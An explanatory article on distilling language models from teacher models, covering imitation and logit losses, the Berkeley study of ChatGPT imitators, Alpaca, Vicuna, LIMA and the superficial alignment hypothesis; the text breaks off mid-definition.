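# Distilled language models that copy a teacher's style without its competence

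## How one language model is trained to imitate another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly because it is cheap. A small student costs less to run than its teacher, and a team that cannot afford to build a leading model can still train a student on one's answers. The student often picks up the teacher's fluency, tone and layout quickly, while its knowledge and problem-solving lag behind. Researchers disagree about how large that gap is and whether it comes from the method itself or from how people have applied it.

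### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

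The model learns these probabilities through training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. The model also learns a good deal about the world this way. To complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", for instance, it must have learned something about Virginia Woolf. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant and often fails to follow instructions.

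Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. It can use the same calculations as pretraining and change only the data.

### The imitation loss

Imitation is fine-tuning on answers that a teacher wrote. The developer needs a number for how badly the student currently predicts those answers, and the usual choice is the average negative log-probability:

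$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ are the *T* tokens of the teacher's answer. Training lowers the average loss. A token adds nothing to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Tanzania and the teacher answers, "The capital is Dodoma." The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

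| Teacher's token | Student's probability (invented) | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| capital | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Dodoma | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The average loss is about 0.82, and most of it comes from "Dodoma", the one token that states the fact. A training step on this sentence therefore corrects the student's prediction of that token most strongly. But the loss also falls if the student improves only on the phrasing. If it gives each of the other four tokens a probability of 0.99, the average drops to about 0.61, even though its chance of naming the right city is still one in twenty.

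During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding tokens, even where it would have generated different ones. It therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Four kinds of teacher signal

Text is the easiest signal to get, because anyone with access to a commercial model can send it prompts and save the replies, even if the company hides the model's probabilities. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training methods, Lambert points out that "distillation" now commonly means training a student on such replies, and he derives the link to the older technical sense. There are far too many possible answers to compute the teacher's probability for each, but if one answer the teacher wrote stands in for all of them, distillation reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that developers use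 teacher text mainly early on, to seed reasoning behaviour before they move to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Text gives the student a complete demonstration that it might never have produced itself, and can include a reasoning trace, the written working before a final answer.

It leaves out the alternatives. "The capital is Dodoma" gives no sign of whether the teacher's next choice would have been Dar es Salaam, which was the capital until 1974, or Nairobi, which is in another country. The teacher's probabilities do contain that information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to match them, working with image and speech recognition. Their illustration is a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and such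 ratios show how the teacher generalises. For language models the technique is logit distillation, and its loss at each position covers the whole vocabulary *V*:

$$\ell_t = -\sum_{a \in V} q_{\text{teacher}}(a)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(a)$$

The imitation loss keeps only the term for the token the teacher wrote.

Hinton and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student at first predicted "3" far too rarely, but once the researchers corrected that single bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when the image showed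 some other digit. The result is strong evidence that a student can gain competence from a teacher's probabilities, though on a far narrower task than conversation. The method requires access to those probabilities, and, as Lambert notes, the two models must divide text into the same tokens. For that reason, developers mostly use it within one laboratory's own family of models.

Both approaches usually train the student on text it didn't write. In use, the student continues from its own text, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step of that answer. This is on-policy distillation. Suppose the student writes "The capital is Dar es Salaam", with the city again as one token. The student gave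 that token a probability of 0.60, and the teacher gives it 0.08 (invented figures). In the version described in *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, the token's score is log 0.08 minus log 0.60, or about −2.0, and training makes the token less likely.

This kind of signal locates the errors the student actually makes. In one of the company's examples, the student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning received the heaviest penalties, while the wrong final answer received none because it followed predictably from the earlier text. However, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, observe that penalizing a token does not identify a good replacement, and that even a capable teacher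 can give misleading guidance after a faulty opening. If the student almost never writes "Dodoma", it will rarely receive a good score for writing it.

In preference distillation, the teacher compares two complete answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes the student favour answers like the winner, for example through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each label holds at most one bit of information and does not show which words decided the choice. But comparisons can cover qualities for which nobody can write a formula, such as tact in a letter of condolence, and the teacher can rank answers it did not write. Lambert estimates that a judgement costs under a cent from a model, against one to ten dollars or more from a person. He describes model judgements as less noisy but more biased, because they are more consistent than people's and so any slant they have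 enters the data systematically.

### Style and competence

To find out what a student model has copied from its teacher, researchers have to measure style and competence separately. Style means an answer's tone, length, layout and expressed confidence, which can change while its claims stay the same. Competence is the share of tasks with checkable answers that a model gets right, including tasks unlike its training examples.

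Competence is easier to isolate than style. MMLU, a common test, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, and a model's tone doesn't affect its score. To measure style, a researcher can count words and headings, or rewrite an answer without changing its claims and see whether readers rate it differently. A win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a rater prefers one model's answer, reflects both competence and style. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) listed users' votes, grades from OpenAI's GPT-4 and MMLU scores as separate measures.

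Style and competence are hard to separate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares how two versions of the same base model answer one question. The version with preference training gives similar information, but at greater length and with numbered lists and bold headings. He objects to calling this "just style", since presentation is part of what people value in an answer. His objection is reasonable, because ten steps are easier to follow in a numbered list than in a paragraph, and that makes the answer more helpful. Expressed confidence is even harder to classify. "The capital is Dodoma" and "the capital is probably Dodoma" name the same city, but they give the reader different reasons to rely on the answer.

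One good score does not establish general competence. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out that a student can come close to its teacher in task accuracy and still differ substantially in how truthful its statements are.

### Copying one task or copying everything

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) distinguishes local imitation from broad imitation. In local imitation, the student learns to copy the teacher on a single task, such as judging whether a tweet is positive or answering questions about Wikipedia entries. In broad imitation, it learns to copy everything the teacher does. This requires an extremely varied set of examples, and the student must still generalise as the teacher would to the many requests they don't cover. Success on one task is therefore poor evidence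 that a student matches its teacher overall.

Early in 2023, two inexpensive models appeared to have done this. On March 13, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) presented a student model that researchers at Stanford had built from Meta's base model LLaMA 7B. They started with 175 human-written examples and had the teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. By Lambert's count, the examples came to about 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the trillion in LLaMA's pretraining. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to its teacher's 89.

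Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, tied on prompts such as email writing and social media posts, where factual errors are unlikely to show. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluation was limited and reported that Alpaca invented facts more readily than its teacher. In one of their examples, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They also noticed that its answers, like text-davinci-003's, were typically shorter than ChatGPT's.

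Seventeen days later, LMSYS, a team from several universities, released *Vicuna* (2023). Vicuna-13B was a larger LLaMA model, fine-tuned for about $300 on some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a public website. LMSYS announced that it had "more than 90%* quality" of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and a note for the asterisk described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 had scored answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale, and Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

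This percentage is a ratio of total marks, not the share of ChatGPT's tasks that Vicuna could do. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions and rated Vicuna's as equal or better on the rest. Vicuna's total also depended on the model it was compared with, and was 638 against ChatGPT but 704 against Alpaca. GPT-4 also gave weak models generous marks. LLaMA-13B, with no fine-tuning, scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or 74% by the same arithmetic. LMSYS acknowledged that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and mathematics, and that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and could get facts wrong.

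The number spread more widely than the caveats. Gudibande and colleagues describe how such claims circulated in the technology world and led many people to believe that the leading companies would soon have no advantage. That belief was reasonable if a few hundred dollars could buy most of ChatGPT's ability, but badly mistaken if the money bought only a model that sounded like ChatGPT.

Researchers have since developed three views of what the student gains. Gudibande and colleagues argued that in cheap, broad imitation, the student picks up the teacher's manner and very little of its ability. A second view, known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that knowledge comes from pretraining and fine-tuning mainly selects a format in which the student can use what it already has. The third is that distillation can give the student abilities it lacked, provided the examples are good and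 numerous enough or the teacher's signal is rich enough.

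## The view that imitation copies manner and not ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in May 2023 that a modest amount of imitation teaches a student model to adopt its teacher's persona and follow instructions, but adds little or nothing to its factual knowledge, coding or problem-solving. The conference version of their paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added tests of arithmetic and summarisation. The models they studied are old and small by today's standards, so their results describe low-budget imitation as people practised it in 2023.

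"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argues that ChatGPT had learned far more from web data than LLaMA had, and that it was unreasonable to expect a small set of ChatGPT's answers to make up the difference. The paper estimates that the imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. For LLaMA-13B, the fraction was closer to one seven-thousandth, since the model was pretrained on a trillion tokens and the largest imitation set had 150 million.

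Seven of the team's eight members had built Koala, a LLaMA student fine-tuned partly on ChatGPT conversations. They reported in *Koala* (AIhub, 2023) that human raters found it competitive with existing models. When the team began the larger study, they were surprised by how good their student models' answers were. They became sceptical after running tests with checkable answers.

### How the experiment worked

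Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT as the teacher and trained students from three base models: OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B). They varied the amount of ChatGPT text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and trained each student for a single pass over its data.

The data for broad imitation came from conversations that people had already posted online. About 50,000 were from ShareGPT, a website that also supplied Vicuna's training data. Another 27,000 answers came from a public dataset that compares ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 came from Discord chat servers. The requests varied widely. In a sample of 50 from ShareGPT, the most common kind asked for a piece of writing, while general questions and coding each made up about 16%.

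The team built two datasets for narrow imitation. One targeted Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. They took ten real question-and-answer pairs, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000. The other dataset contained ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages.

They then had 71 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk compare students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The raters didn't know which model wrote which answer, and they chose the better one or called it a tie. Three people rated each prompt, and the majority vote decided the result. GPT-4 also judged answers to the same prompts. To measure competence, they tested the students on MMLU, Natural Questions, HumanEval (writing short programs) and GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems).

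The choice of prompts probably helped the student models. The team removed coding requests from the human comparison because crowd workers could not review them reliably. That was sensible, but it also excluded a kind of task where a polished answer can fail outright.

### High ratings and flat benchmarks

Raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that raters preferred the student. In a hypothetical comparison of two equally good models, if raters called a tie on 40% of prompts and split the rest evenly, each model would be "equal or better" on 70%. Even so, a rating near parity was remarkable for a 13B model built from free data. GPT-4's judgements followed the same pattern, with a somewhat stronger preference for ChatGPT.

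The ratings rose quickly with the first imitation data and then levelled off. Gudibande and colleagues report that on the benchmarks MMLU, Natural Questions, HumanEval and GSM8K, the 13B student matched its base model or scored below it, however much broad imitation data from ChatGPT they added.

They reported results separately for Natural Questions and for summarising CNN and Daily Mail news stories. The Natural Questions score is the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. The summarisation score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

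| Training | Natural Questions, 7B | Natural Questions, 13B | Summaries, 7B | Summaries, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Narrow imitation | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

After broad imitation, both students answered fewer factual questions correctly. The 7B model's score fell by seven points and the 13B model's by five. Crowd workers had rated students of this kind close to ChatGPT.

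The summarization results fit the view less well. Broad imitation raised the 7B student's ROUGE-1 score by 6.6 points, almost as much as the 7.1 points from training on 200,000 examples of the exact task, though the team describes the gains from broad imitation as slight. Some of the gain may be style, since ROUGE-1 is sensitive to the length and shape of a summary, but the researchers had chosen the score as a measure of ability.

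### What the students copied

To explain the high ratings, the team measured how closely the students' answers resembled ChatGPT's. They also generated a second ChatGPT answer to each prompt and compared it with the first. ChatGPT does not repeat itself exactly, so the last column below gives a rough ceiling on how similar any imitator's answers could be.

| Measure | LLaMA base | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
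|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The student gradually learned to use lists. On prompts for which ChatGPT wrote a list, the student wrote one half the time after 20 million tokens and was almost as consistent as ChatGPT after 150 million. This takes some judgement about when to use a list, because the measure counts only those prompts.

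The imitation model learned to write summary paragraphs sooner. The base model almost never wrote one when ChatGPT did. After training on 20 million tokens of imitation data, the model wrote one in 40% of those cases, and another 130 million tokens raised this to only 48%.

Word overlap doubled at the start and then barely changed. It closed about 77% of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT, the smallest share of any measure, compared with 97% for lists. One plausible reason is that word choice depends partly on content. A student model without the knowledge needed for a good answer will use different words, however well it has learned the layout.

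The base model had a slight tendency to write longer answers where ChatGPT wrote shorter ones. After training on 80 million tokens, the student's answers were long and short in mostly the same places as ChatGPT's.

The student learned tone fastest. At the smallest amount of data shown, GPT-4 rated 99% of the student's answers as authoritative, about the same share as for ChatGPT's own. Readers therefore couldn't use a confident tone to judge whether a particular answer was right, since the student used it for nearly everything. The students also learned to avoid toxic language, as ChatGPT does.

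### A well-written wrong answer

The team illustrates the problem with a question about reinforcement learning: how does the actor-critic method improve on an older one called REINFORCE?

A program learning to play a video game with REINFORCE plays a whole game, then makes each of its moves more likely in proportion to the score that followed. This is noisy, because a bad move in a lucky game also gets credit. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how well the game should go from a given position. The actor, which chooses the moves, learns from the difference between the actual result and that estimate. A move gets credit only if things went better than expected, so learning is steadier.

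ChatGPT's answer contains this explanation. It describes the critic, notes that the critic reduces the variance of the updates, and defines the "advantage" as the difference between an action's return and the state's estimated value. One of its three points is weak because ChatGPT lists function approximation as an improvement, but REINFORCE can use it too. The team calls the answer mostly correct.

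The student's answer looks much the same. It opens with an overview, gives four numbered differences and closes with a paragraph that begins, like ChatGPT's, with "Overall". But each of the four differences is wrong:

- It contrasts the single critic in actor-critic methods with a separate critic for each action in REINFORCE. Standard REINFORCE has no critic, which is the main difference between the two.
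- It makes the same contrast for actors. REINFORCE has one policy that covers all the actions.
- It credits actor-critic methods with learning "the policy and actor simultaneously". The actor is the policy.
- It gives actor-critic methods an "optimistic estimate" for choosing actions, and has REINFORCE use the critic's estimate instead. The standard actor-critic method needs no such optimism, and REINFORCE again has no critic to consult.

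Gudibande and colleagues call this answer completely inaccurate. That is slightly harsh, because the opening sentence correctly identifies the actor with the policy and the critic with the value estimate, although the third point then contradicts it. The student's answer also omits noise in the updates, and without that it doesn't answer the question.

A crowd worker might accept this answer because every sentence is grammatical and uses the right vocabulary, and each numbered point has the form of a comparison. To reject it, the reader has to know that REINFORCE has no critic, or notice that "policy" and "actor" began as the same thing. The team concluded that evaluation needs subject experts and harder prompts.

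### Where narrow imitation qualifies the view

The claim that imitation copies manner and not ability is too broad even for the team's own results. Training on 6,000 examples suited to the task raised the 13B student's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, closing seven of the eleven points between LLaMA and ChatGPT. The 7B student closed five of fourteen points. On summaries, narrow imitation closed half the gap between the 13B student and ChatGPT.

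So text from a teacher can raise a student's score on tasks with checkable answers. The broad data lacked enough examples like those in the test, and the team reports that students improved on tasks the imitation data covered heavily. Their negative conclusion is about matching ChatGPT across everything it does. They argue that this would require an extremely large and varied dataset, much closer in size to pretraining data, and they are unsure whether anyone could or should build it.

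What the narrow students learned is less clear. The 6,000 pairs can hardly have contained the answers to most of the test questions, so the students probably became better at retrieving facts learned in pretraining. The team describes fine-tuning as a way to extract a model's existing knowledge. The examples also matched the test's format of short questions with answers of a few words, so improvement on the test does not show that a student would do better on unfamiliar tasks.

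### A chat model taking a short-answer test

The drop from 20 to 15 might reflect how the test was scored rather than a loss of knowledge, and this possibility needs to be ruled out. Natural Questions gave credit only for an exact match. If the reference answer is "Dodoma", a student that replies "The capital is Dodoma" scores zero, although its answer is correct. Broad imitation trains a student to write in full sentences, as ChatGPT does, so a student that copies this style more closely may score worse on this test.

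The team recognized that wordy answers could be marked wrong, so they gave the model three examples and told it to use "one to two words at most". They acknowledged a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks, and left open whether mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning could reduce it. But they did not have people check the rejected answers, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from lost knowledge and how much from wordiness.

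Other evidence suggests that wordiness could matter. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that exact matching severely underestimates accuracy, and that most of its failures come from differences in phrasing. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that human checkers and a word-matching score ranked models differently on Natural Questions itself. ChatGPT's score of 31 is probably too low because of such phrasing differences, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than eleven points.

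In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a similar fall when they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT conversations and tested it on TyDi QA, a set of questions in eleven languages. Its score dropped from 43.2 to 30.5, and a 65B model's dropped from 56.8 to 31.6. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, because each question came with a passage that contained the answer. The scoring rewards overlap with a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score. Wang and colleagues suspect the style of the data, along with some forgetting of languages other than English.

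Format cannot explain everything, though. The student did not improve on MMLU, even though the Berkeley team looked only at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so a chatty manner could not lower its score.

### Other researchers did find gains

Other teams have had the most trouble reproducing the study's flat MMLU result. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT, its score rose from 42.3 to 49.3 on MMLU, from 14.5 to 27.0 in arithmetic, and from 28.6 to 34.1 in coding. They replied directly to the Berkeley paper, arguing that because results varied so much with the dataset, imitation could bring significant improvements if the data covered a wide enough range of skills.

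Some of the MMLU gain may come from training on the question format. Wang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, which puts a base model at a disadvantage. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the base LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 on the same test with five examples in the prompt.

But gains appeared in that setting too. The 7B results compare MMLU with GPT-4's average mark out of ten for the model's answers in conversation:

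| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | GPT-4's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8M | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 184M | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all the data | 370M | 47.1 | 6.00 |

The last column supports the Berkeley account of style. Training on three thousand conversations more than doubled the base model's score, from 2.74 to 5.95, and using more than seventy times as much data added almost nothing. The MMLU column, however, contradicts the Berkeley account of competence. The 7B student trained on all the data matched a model almost twice its size that had not had this training.

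The published results don't establish why the studies differ. The largest Vicuna dataset was more than twice the size of Berkeley's, but the gain was already large at 184 million tokens, not far above Berkeley's maximum. The teams also filtered their conversations differently and used different training settings. Two sets of experiments found improvement with much the same kind of data, so the flat benchmark scores look like a result of one setup and not a general rule.

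The evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim. Imitation improved the ability of Wang and colleagues' ShareGPT student, but by much less than its conversation suggested. The student closed about 27% of the gap to ChatGPT on MMLU, 20% in arithmetic and 9% in coding, based on the ChatGPT scores they report. Its conversational answers, however, beat those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 70.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

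### A better base model or more imitation data

Adding imitation data did not help, while moving from a 1.5B base model to a 7B and then a 13B one raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores. The Berkeley team therefore concluded in its preprint that open-source developers should work on better base models and not rely on "the shortcut of imitating proprietary systems".

The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only three base models, and the smallest, GPT-2, is from an older family than the LLaMA models. GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in training data as well as size, so the curve combines several kinds of improvement. Gudibande and colleagues note that they used size only as a stand-in for quality.

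Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training four base models of about 7 billion weights on the same mixture of human-written and model-written examples. The average score over six tests was 22.2 for OPT, 26.2 for Pythia, 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for LLaMA-2. OPT had been pretrained on 180 billion tokens and LLaMA-2 on two trillion. These results are good evidence for the Berkeley team's belief that the base model matters a great deal.

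Fine-tuning data can still matter a lot. Before this training, LLaMA-2 led LLaMA by about ten points on MMLU, and afterwards by only four. On arithmetic the gap widened, with LLaMA-2 rising from 12 to 37 and LLaMA from 10 to 25. The better base model showed its advantage in arithmetic only after training on the right examples.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied the trade-off systematically, with models from 1 to 16 billion weights. They found that a student's loss on a task fits this formula:

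$$\hat{L}(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here *X* is the size of the base model, *D* is the amount of fine-tuning data, and *E* is the loss that would remain however much either increased. *A*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the model's size multiplies the first term by 2 to the power −*α*, and doubling the data multiplies it by 2 to the power −*β*. If *α* were 0.2 and *β* were 0.1 (invented values), doubling the model's size would cut that term by 13%, and doubling the data would cut it by 7%.

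Under this formula, more data always helps a little, which is hard to reconcile with flat curves. Which of the two factors is better to increase depends on their exponents, which Zhang and colleagues found to vary widely by task and fine-tuning method. They tested translation and summarisation, using existing datasets rather than a teacher's conversations, and warn that the pattern may not carry over to more open-ended writing. They expect extra data to help most when the task is well defined, which agrees with the Berkeley results on narrow imitation.

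A team that can download a stronger base model for free should do so. If the team would have to build one, the choice also depends on cost, and the Berkeley comparison leaves out how the cost of pretraining compares with that of more or better examples. The revised paper's claim that work on base models is "higher leverage" needs that information.

### The authors' caveats and how the claim changed

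Gudibande and colleagues list three things that could change their conclusions. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during training, which would inflate its scores and the apparent gap. They used only supervised training on the teacher's text, and a developer could instead have the teacher guide reinforcement learning, for instance by judging the student's answers. They gathered their data by taking what people had posted, and selecting requests where the student most needed help might improve it more with the same number of tokens.

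The last two limits are serious because they leave out most of what developers now mean by distillation. The study did not test on-policy distillation, or training on a teacher's probabilities or carefully selected reasoning traces, and later students trained in such ways have done far better. The team also worried that any copying of a better-informed teacher may train the student to guess.

Gudibande and colleagues softened their wording between versions. The abstract of their 2023 preprint calls imitation "a false promise". The 2024 abstract describes imitation as useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but as falling short of its full promise "in many ways". The title still includes "false promise". In one respect, the later abstract is less favorable to imitation. It drops the earlier suggestion that an "unwieldy amount of imitation data" could bridge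 the capability gap, although the body of the paper still discusses that possibility.

The team also concluded that a company whose lead comes from its base model is at little risk from low-cost imitators. A company that fine-tunes a freely available model on private data is more exposed, because a rival can start from the same base and copy the behaviour. This prediction is narrower than the claim that imitation doesn't work, and the results on style support it well.

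Some researchers still hold a version of the view. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang for the claim that smaller distilled models improve largely by replicating style, and less by learning to reason. According to *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), developers usually count a student model as successful when its outputs are close to the teacher's in meaning, wording or task results. Similar wording alone is a poor guide to ability. The Berkeley student models came to share twice as many words with ChatGPT as their base model had, but their scores on factual questions fell.

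## The view that fine-tuning only brings out what the base model already has

A student's test scores can rise after fine-tuning even if it has learned nothing new about the subject. A base model may respond to an arithmetic problem with another problem, because lists of problems are common in its pretraining text. If a few examples train it to answer instead, its score jumps, even though it learned all of its arithmetic in pretraining. On the view that fine-tuning only brings out what the base model already has, most of a student's gains from distillation are of this kind.

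Gudibande and colleagues argued that imitation makes a student look more capable than it is. The second view is that the base model was already more capable than it looked, and imitation gives it a format in which the ability shows. The gains from narrow imitation on Natural Questions would then be real, but the teacher would have contributed the form of the answers, not the facts. If a teacher supplies only a format, human-written examples, or even a well-designed prompt, should work about as well as the teacher's answers.

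### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA*. By "alignment" they mean the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They propose that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a patient explanation, but an assistant should mostly write patient explanations. If alignment only has to teach that choice of format, a small set of examples should be enough.

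Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens, and called the result LIMA. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied questions and answers in a uniform style, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and began many of their own by acknowledging the question. People wrote the answers, so there was no teacher model.

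Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Bard's in 58%. The Berkeley study's figures also include ties. LIMA did better than a 65B version of Alpaca, which was trained on 52 times as many examples, all written by a teacher model. Part of that advantage may be due to length, since Alpaca's answers tend to be short.

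A smaller experiment supports the hypothesis more directly. None of the 1,000 training examples was a multi-turn conversation, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are very little to learn conversation from, so the base model probably had most of the ability already, although the test sample is small.

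The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence, because crowd workers' preferences do not measure knowledge. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues print, LIMA refers to the moment when Neil Armstrong took his first step on the Moon. A few turns later, it describes Buzz Aldrin stepping out first, followed by Armstrong. The right fact was available from pretraining, but the fine-tuned model did not use it reliably.

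### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version to see what fine-tuning changes. The chat model wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and ranked its possible next tokens by probability. They called a position unshifted if the chat model's token came first in the base model's ranking, marginal if it came second or third, and shifted if it came lower.

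Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. In one answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were unshifted. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or the openings of refusals, and they were most common near the start of an answer. The pattern also held for Vicuna-7B, a student of ChatGPT, so it is not limited to models that learned from human preferences.

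These percentages understate how much fine-tuning changed, because they count every token equally. If fine-tuning corrected only the last word of an answer, producing "The capital is Dodoma", most of the tokens would be unshifted even though the answer had gone from wrong to right. The base model also predicted each token from the chat model's text up to that point, and continuing a well-planned answer is easier than planning one.

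Lin and colleagues therefore tried to produce an assistant without fine-tuning. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three sample answers in the style of ChatGPT, with numbered points and a closing summary. They used OpenAI's models to score the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, against 4.44 for its fine-tuned version, and Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 against 4.67. The weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47.

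Since the prompt changed no weights, the knowledge in those answers came almost entirely from pretraining. Fine-tuning even seems to have hidden one fact, because the prompted Mistral model gave the correct answer that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta, while the fine-tuned version's answer denied it. But high scores from a model judge are open to the same doubts as high scores from crowd workers. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding and mathematics.

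### How much information adaptation takes

One objection is that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capability". Some critics took the hypothesis to mean that scores should soon stop rising as fine-tuning data grows, but found that they often keep rising. Supporters could reply that a format may take a while to learn, and neither side could settle the matter without definitions.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both words with a quantity that researchers can estimate. Their definition has four steps:

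1. Specify a task as a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For school arithmetic, the inputs are word problems, and a correct answer scores 1.
2. Choose a target score, such as 70%.
3. Imagine every computer program that reaches the target without a language model. The length of the shortest one, in bits, is the task's complexity. For word problems it must be very long, because the program has to interpret English.
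4. Now let the program use a particular model's weights without counting their length. The shortest program that reaches the target gives the task's complexity conditional on that model.

In symbols, the last quantity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

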